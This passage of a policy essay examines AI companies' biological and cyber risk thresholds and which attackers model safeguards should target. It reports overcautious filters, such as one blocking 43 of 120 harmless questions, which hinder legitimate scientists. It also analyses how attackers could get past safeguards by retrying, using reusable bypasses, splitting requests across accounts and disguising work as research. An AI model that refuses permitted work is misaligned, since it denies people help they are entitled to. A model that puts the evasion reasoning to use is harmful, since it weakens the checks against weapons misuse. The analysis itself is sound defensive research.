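| Anyone | Known | Critical | High | Tier 2 | CB-1 |
| Experts | Novel but weak | High | None | Tier 1 | None |
| Experts or well-resourced teams | Novel and highly dangerous | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 | CB-2 |

Only the 2023 scale mentions people with no training. The other columns group them with people who have basic training, because a model that could help the general public could presumably help science graduates too.

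Under the 2023 scale, models would help experts with known threats first, then people with basic training, and finally everyone. This order agrees with the argument that models make specialists dangerous before novices. The newer thresholds leave out the start of that sequence. They also imply that models will help novices with known threats before they help experts with highly dangerous new ones. This is plausible because combining published knowledge should be easier for a model than designing something new that works.

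Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their education. Its September 2025 level for these weapons concerned help to attackers with low to medium resources. A novice and a virologist working alone on the same budget would both fit that description, so it is less likely to overlook the virologist. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the company's framework, welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels added alongside the existing Critical Capability Levels, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Broad wording leaves more to that judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as a medium-resourced attacker.

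For cyberattacks, OpenAI mostly defines its levels by what the model can do. In 2023 a model was "medium" if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by at least halving the time those tasks took. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Defining levels this way suits a field in which an agent can carry out the steps itself. It also means that OpenAI's cyber levels, unlike its biological ones, cover a professional who could already break into one network and can now break into ten.

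### How the companies have classed their models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against help with these weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. The evidence came mainly from written plans. Anthropic had also run an eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 and seen no benefit from Claude. But even the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks, which made Anthropic doubt that tacit knowledge was as large an obstacle as many people thought.

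OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent as High for biology. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A model's classification is therefore weak evidence that novices could succeed with it, and Active Site's null result is consistent with both companies' decisions.

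In June 2026 Anthropic again treated a new model, Mythos 5, as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, speeding up expert teams developing a novel weapon and materially improving their chances of success.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can sometimes make up for missing specialist knowledge. But all six teams had the model, and a difference between so few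 teams could easily have other causes.

Anthropic argued that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold because its original ideas were weak and its judgement was poor. The model tended to extend whatever plan it was given, sometimes even after noticing flaws in it. Anthropic also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise in science and language models. The need for expertise is more reassuring about novices than about the attackers CB-2 describes, because a well-resourced team can recruit people with both kinds.

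Anthropic also applied a more cautious standard to CB-1 than to CB-2. It treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default because it had no compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and decided that the model fell just short, while accepting that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If Anthropic had applied the CB-1 standard to CB-2, it would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as CB-2.

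The decision mattered less in practice than it might have, because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology. Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in September 2026, when it again judged that its best model fell short of replacing rare experts.

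Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop chemical or biological weapons, but it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. The judgement about novices bears directly on CB-1. Speeding up experts matters for CB-2 only if the threat is novel, and for neither threshold if the threat is known.

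OpenAI's definitions may change soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews, tighter containment during training and more monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published new definitions for biology, so the 2025 wording still seems to apply.

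### The criticism that companies focus on lone attackers

In their Time essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work concentrates too heavily on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and that this leaves states and organised groups dangerously under-examined. Their concern fits the model Nelson had earlier worked on with Sandberg, in which long pathways favour powerful attackers.

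They also object that tests on pandemic viruses cannot stand in for tests on chemical weapons, explosives or diseases that do not spread, because each involves different technical steps. They add that someone who uses AI for a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one, so a company that watches only for the worst case could miss the warning.

OpenAI does roughly what the critics object to. Its 2025 framework says it will prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 partly answer the complaint, since they included a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three others had only the internet. CB-2 also refers explicitly to well-resourced teams. The criticism therefore applies best to the companies' thresholds for *known* threats, which describe only people with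 basic training.

The main reply is that a model can help weak attackers most, because a state programme can hire the specialists whose knowledge a novice would have to get from a model. Righetti's estimates partly support this, but they leave out states and larger groups, so they cannot show that those attackers matter less. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 also weakens the reply, since it suggests that a model can now materially help teams that already have experts.

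Companies may also study novices because they can recruit undergraduates for a trial, but have little way of finding out on their own which step is holding up a foreign weapons programme. Anthropic says it chose to focus on non-experts after consulting biodefence specialists. It accepts that non-experts are far from the only danger and notes that governments know more about attackers' plans. Hersman and Nelson agree that companies lack the necessary classified intelligence, and add that governments know less than companies do about the companies' models and suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances could see both kinds of information.

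Older frameworks may have the opposite bias. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists convened more than 50 experts, several of whom said that many risk frameworks assume only a small set of well-resourced actors and institutions have dangerous biological abilities. Thresholds for novices correct that assumption, so adding a threshold for stronger attackers would make more sense than replacing companies' existing ones.

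### Specialists who need help at one or two steps

The eight-step example shows how the current thresholds could miss a trained attacker. Help with the two steps unfamiliar to the specialist gave her nearly an even chance of success, but the same help left novices almost certain to fail. For a known threat, a model that gives only this help does too little for novices to reach High or CB-1, and it does not reach Critical or CB-2 because nothing about the threat is new. The 2023 scale would have rated the model medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

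Righetti's central figures give a rough idea of how much risk this could leave out. If a model doubled the laboratory success of biologists with doctorates and helped nobody else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.16% to 0.28%. That rise is much smaller than the one in his full scenario, so on these numbers the companies were right to put novices first. But an increase of nearly three quarters is still too large to ignore.

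The gap matters less once a model has crossed the novice threshold, because the resulting safeguards can block dangerous requests from experts as well as novices. Both companies have treated their leading models as having crossed that threshold since 2025. Experts are most likely to benefit from models below the threshold, such as those released before 2025 or weaker models released since.

OpenAI's 2025 framework can include expert attackers. It tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. This criterion excludes help given to a biologist who could already make a biological weapon, but it does not exclude help given to one who would have been stopped by a single step.

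However, bringing back the medium level in its old form would not help much. Almost any model that is useful to biologists could increase an expert's ability in some way, so nearly every frontier model would qualify. A better threshold would be whether the model makes success likely for trained people who lack one part of the pathway and would probably fail without it. Existing trials with experts are too small to show whether a model does this. If developers applied their "cannot rule out" standard in the meantime, they would probably have to treat most frontier models as already over the new threshold.

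## Which users safeguards should target

A safeguard that checks each request works better against novices than specialists, even if it treats their requests identically, because novices need help with more steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request for help with any one step has a 50% chance of getting past a model's safeguards and a 10% chance of setting off an alert. A novice who needs help with eight steps would get all of it 0.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a specialist who needs help with two. The novice would set off at least one alert 57% of the time, and the specialist 19%.

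The figures of 0.4% and 25% hold only if one refusal ends the attempt, but a person who gets no help with a step can still try it unaided. In the earlier eight-step example, a model without safeguards raised the novice's chance of completing the pathway from 0.4% to 17%, and the specialist's from 7% to 47%. If safeguards blocked half of their requests, those chances would fall to about 3% for the novice and 22% for the specialist. The novice would lose more than four fifths of what the model had added, and the specialist about three fifths. Safeguards would still work better against the novice, but by a smaller margin than if one refusal ended the attempt.

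### When needing more help stops being a weakness

The novice's disadvantage also depends on each request being a separate test. The next table changes that assumption in two ways.

| Situation | Gets help at all eight steps | Gets help at both of two steps | At least one alert in eight steps | At least one alert in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 0.4% | 25% | 57% | 19% |
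| Up to three tries at each step | 34% | 77% | 76% | 30% |
| One bypass, with a 50% chance of working, that covers every step | 50% | 50% | 57% | 19% |

Retries help the novice far more than the specialist, though they also produce more alerts. A developer worried about novices should therefore pay close attention to people who keep asking after a refusal.

A reusable bypass removes the novice's disadvantage, because the novice no longer faces a separate risk of being blocked at each step. Finding one takes skill with AI rather than knowledge of biology, and a novice may be able to copy someone else's. Safeguards may also be weaker than the example assumes, since few of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial seemed to have difficulty with them. If each request had a 95% chance of getting through, all eight would get through 66% of the time.

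Alerts are useful only if someone connects and acts on them. Suppose a company investigates an account only after two alerts. It would investigate 19% of the people who made eight requests from one account and 1% of those who made two requests. It would never investigate anyone who used a different account for each request, unless it could tell that the accounts belonged to the same person.

False alarms make this harder. If 100,000 legitimate biologists each made two sensitive requests, and 1% of those requests triggered an alert, about 2,000 innocent people would be flagged. An attacker who made two requests would be flagged 19% of the time. If reviewers could examine only 200 of the flagged accounts, chosen at random, they would reach the attacker about 2% of the time overall.

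### Watching for coaching

If novices matter most, a developer should monitor whole conversations and accounts and block step-by-step coaching. A novice can find many individual facts elsewhere, but weeks of patient coaching on one project are harder to replace. Such coaching also leaves a long record, which would give a monitoring system many chances to detect a dangerous project. At the average rate in Active Site's laboratory trial, a participant with access to models would have sent nearly 900 prompts over the full 39 sessions.

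Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 largely followed this reasoning. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says the model's filters targeted "extended, end-to-end" work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not meant to block general science or commonly available information.

In September 2026, Anthropic explained that it had aimed its 2025 safeguards mostly at novices recreating known weapons because its tests showed that its models that year were well below the level needed to help sophisticated users with dangerous research. That choice was reasonable if the tests were right, but the trials with experts were small. A filter designed to stop long projects could also miss a specialist who needs help with only one part.

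### When a single request looks like ordinary research

A specialist's request may be impossible to judge from its wording, because a vaccine researcher could ask the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

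Anthropic's blocking of several researchers in 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which users safeguards should target. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to study changes to a mosquito-borne virus. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the changes would have made the virus more transmissible and more dangerous, but Anthropic did not allege that the researchers meant any harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research.

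Anthropic banned the accounts because the users were doing sensitive work and concealing it. The concealment was important evidence, since the research could have had a legitimate purpose. A scientist in a permitted country who described the same project openly, under her own name, might not have attracted attention. These cases therefore do not show how many specialists with harmful aims go unnoticed.

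Some of the requests came through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. When many people reach a model through one intermediary, the developer may not know which requests belong to the same person, so the platform may have to check identities and keep records itself.

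Anthropic found similar problems in its investigations of conventional weapons. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to seek equipment for military customers, and each quotation, tender document or supplier search looked mundane on its own. A freelance team building software for attack drones used eight of its nine linked accounts only for ordinary work. In the weapons development cases, people who already had the relevant expertise spread their work over many sessions, so the whole project was visible only to someone who looked at those sessions together.

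These cases support the view that examining single requests is a poor way to find specialists, although none of them is biological. If specialists matter most, a developer needs to know who is asking and which institution is responsible for them. Controls on materials also matter more, because even someone who needs only one answer from a model still has to obtain everything else.

### Who gets approved access

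Developers have begun to loosen restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the most detailed requirements. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a more limited scheme, and its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) covers a specialised model that became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* gives an applicant's account of Anthropic's cyber programme.

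| Programme | Who can qualify | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI's special access programme | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on sensitive biology, but no help with weaponisation |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible life-science organisations | OpenAI's specialised life-sciences models |
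| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted people and organisations doing security work | Looser cyber safeguards |

An applicant to OpenAI's biology programme must prove their affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit their institution's mission. The institution promises to have ways of reporting misconduct, to review who has access, and to run background checks where appropriate. It must also name someone responsible for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. The conditions for GPT-Rosalind include work that improves human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also pays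 for selected developers and government partners to use the model for pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. In late August, its *Expanding support for scientists* said that most biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models, though the first participants had joined a programme for Mythos-class models that Anthropic was setting up with the US government. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said that Anthropic expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a vendor's guide, described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only at that point.

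All these programmes give the fewest restrictions to people who, on average, need the least help. That makes sense if the aim is to keep out novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them, but less sense if the main worry is a trained person with one or two gaps in their expertise. For example, a virologist at an approved institution might use her approved account to get the help she needs in a neighbouring field.

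Approval can still make an attacker less dangerous, but this depends mostly on her institution. Colleagues, access reviewers and a named supervisor can notice things that a developer cannot, such as work unrelated to her job. If she has given her real name, she also knows that investigators could trace the work back to her. But the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters had a real post in an official laboratory, so he would have passed a check of identity and affiliation alone.

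A group could also create an institution for the purpose. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional exercise for 14 senior officials and experts at that year's Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, an extremist group with trained microbiologists and virologists posed as a biotechnology start-up to obtain equipment and synthetic DNA, then made a virus that killed 60 million people. The exercise cannot show how likely such a deception is to work, but it is a useful test case for any vetting scheme. A long record of published work or inspections by an outside regulator would be much harder to fake than a respectable mission statement, which a new company can write in an afternoon.

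Companies should not expect vetting to catch many attackers, because there are probably few. Righetti's central figures imply about one attempt every 22 years among the world's 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates. If a scheme approved all of them and caught nobody in a decade, that would be only weak evidence that it worked or that it was unnecessary.

### Scientists whom safeguards turn away

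Strict safeguards hinder legitimate scientists, and that harm is easier to see than the attacks the safeguards prevent. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 reduced these transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update probably helped mostly patients, students and doctors, because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

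In an informal test from around the launch, published by seconds0, Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. With so few questions per subject, that difference could be chance, but a filter that blocked every high-school biology question it was given was clearly not separating novices from specialists. The test predates the August update, so the filter probably blocks far fewer of these questions now.

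Working scientists have also complained about less restricted models. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 that Claude Code blocked harmless content, and cites user reports of problems with computational work on the structure of biological molecules. Some people with approved exemptions for cyber work found that the exemptions did not apply when they connected through their own software. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

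None of these figures measure the share of legitimate scientists' requests that safeguards refuse. People who get a useful answer seldom report it, and others may have stopped asking. Without that share, it is hard to tell whether approved access solves the problem or mainly helps large institutions with lawyers and security staff. Independent researchers and small laboratories may find OpenAI's conditions hard to meet, even if their work is ordinary.

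Anthropic has tried to make its restrictions on cyber work more precise. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software but cannot write code to exploit them, and its cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms than the previous ones. This lets people who defend networks find weaknesses without special approval. The restriction probably stops novices more effectively than professionals, since a professional who learns where a flaw is may be able to write the exploit herself.

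### What open-weight models change

A developer can refuse requests or ban accounts only on a system it runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it in private for as long as they like. Developers can build refusals into a model before releasing it, but some do little of this, and users may be able to remove the refusals. CSIS quotes Amodei's claim in early 2025 that a DeepSeek model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving dangerous biological information. Amodei runs a competitor, but CSIS also says that testers found DeepSeek's R1 easier to trick into giving harmful answers than its Western counterparts. The developers of Evo, a biological design tool, left harmful viral data out of its training material, but users were able to undo that protection after release.

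A specialist who needs modest help with one step may therefore not need a frontier model. Anthropic's weapons cases include a Chinese military researcher who used Claude alongside a second model, which he ran on an internal network and connected to his targeting software. Anthropic could ban his account but could not remove the second model. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation software that would keep working without Claude. However, Anthropic does not say how good the researcher's second model was, and his use of both suggests that Claude still gave him some extra help.

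The lag of four to seven months that AISI found for open-weight models applies only to cyber tasks. In biology, the lag could be longer if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, or shorter if the necessary knowledge is already common. Even with a reliable average for biology, we would not know when an open model could help with a particular step.

Part of the reason is that lag measures how long open models take to match the frontier, whereas a step requires a fixed level of ability. Suppose closed models could fill a specialist's one gap from January 2025, but could not coach a novice through all eight steps until June 2026. With a six-month lag, open models could help the specialist from July 2025 but could not help the novice until December 2026. Refusing both people's requests in October 2026 would therefore delay only the novice.

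The lag may also differ from step to step. Suppose open models matched the frontier at four steps and were a year behind at the other four. The average lag would be six months, but a novice who needed help at all eight steps would wait a year, and a specialist who needed help at only one would wait either a year or not at all, depending on the step.

Someone who can download an open model may still be unable to use it well. The strongest open models need expensive hardware, though people can rent it, and a virologist may have no experience of running them. A company's own chatbot is easier to use, so its safeguards can still stop people who would not look for an alternative. These safeguards are least effective against an attacker with both scientific training and skill with AI.

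A similar problem arises when a developer switches risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic sends biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. This protects against someone who needs Fable 5's full ability, but a specialist whose knowledge gap is small enough for Opus 5 to fill can still get the help she needs, unless Opus 5's own safeguards stop her.

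### Controls on materials

Controls on materials work regardless of which model an attacker used, if any. The best-known is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. CSIS notes that the two Canadian scientists who rebuilt an extinct animal virus bought its DNA in fragments from such a company. Even experts, then, may depend on an outside supplier.

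Screening also affects novices and specialists more equally than a limit on advice does. If screening halved everyone's chance of obtaining materials, it would halve everyone's chance of completing the pathway. With full help from a model, the novice's chance would fall from 17% to about 8%, and the specialist's from 47% to about 24%. Screening would therefore prevent more successes per attempt among specialists, although they need less help from the model.

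The effect is no longer equal if specialists can pass the check more easily. A biologist at a real laboratory has a believable reason to order DNA, while a novice ordering to a home address does not. Screening is also less effective against novel threats, because a list cannot include something nobody has made yet. According to CSIS, US lists of regulated organisms and toxins contain 63 items, or about 150 including those the government restricts for export. CSIS recommends judging sequences by what they might do. This would help against specialists working on novel threats, but predicting function is much harder than matching a list.

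Model safeguards can help protect these controls. Righetti's threshold for operational help includes advice on getting past DNA screening and avoiding the police. A model that refused such advice would not weaken the screening, even if it answered ordinary laboratory questions. This is one of the few restrictions that would hinder a specialist's misuse without obstructing her legitimate research.

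*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends that suppliers check records of how a DNA sequence was designed before they make it, which would connect the two kinds of safeguard. It also recommends enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment. Design records would be most useful when the customer had used a monitored tool. Someone who used an open-weight model might have no trustworthy record to show, so suppliers would have to decide whether to refuse such customers, many of whom would be honest scientists.

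### States and determined groups

A state programme can make its own DNA, train its own staff and run its own models, so it is hard to block its access to any of these. Threats of punishment may work better. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures to control information, restrict materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. RAND considers only attacks about ten times as severe as COVID-19 or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). RAND distinguishes six types of attacker, from an individual with few resources to a state with research close to that of the United States.

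| Attacker | Controls on information and materials | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | Probably the best defence | Uncertain, because some attackers expect to die |
| Specialist working alone | Help most at the steps she cannot do | May work if she has a career to lose and expects investigators to identify her |
| Ideological group | Can disrupt many attempts | Weak |
| State programme | Can slow it but probably not stop it | Probably the best defence |

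The entries for ideological groups and states, and the view that controls can stop lone attackers, follow ScholarPeer's account of RAND's argument. The rest are inferences from what each attacker has and lacks. Deterring a state also requires that investigators can find out who was responsible, and that the state believes they can. An attacker who thought an outbreak would look natural would have much less to fear. Better methods of detecting outbreaks and tracing their source would therefore strengthen deterrence as well as the medical response.

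RAND also suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies should share warning signs, which might help with specialists whose behaviour looks unremarkable to each of them. Suppose an AI company and a DNA supplier each flag one innocent customer in 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only one innocent customer in 400, and reviewers would have time to look at those cases closely. But the mistakes would often be related. A virologist developing a vaccine might worry both companies for the same innocent reason, so the customers flagged by both would still include many legitimate scientists.

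Several of RAND's measures would be less effective if the United States adopted them alone, because attackers could use suppliers in other countries. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build. If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, governments would have to start on those measures well before they had clear evidence that a frontier model could guide a novice through a whole attack.
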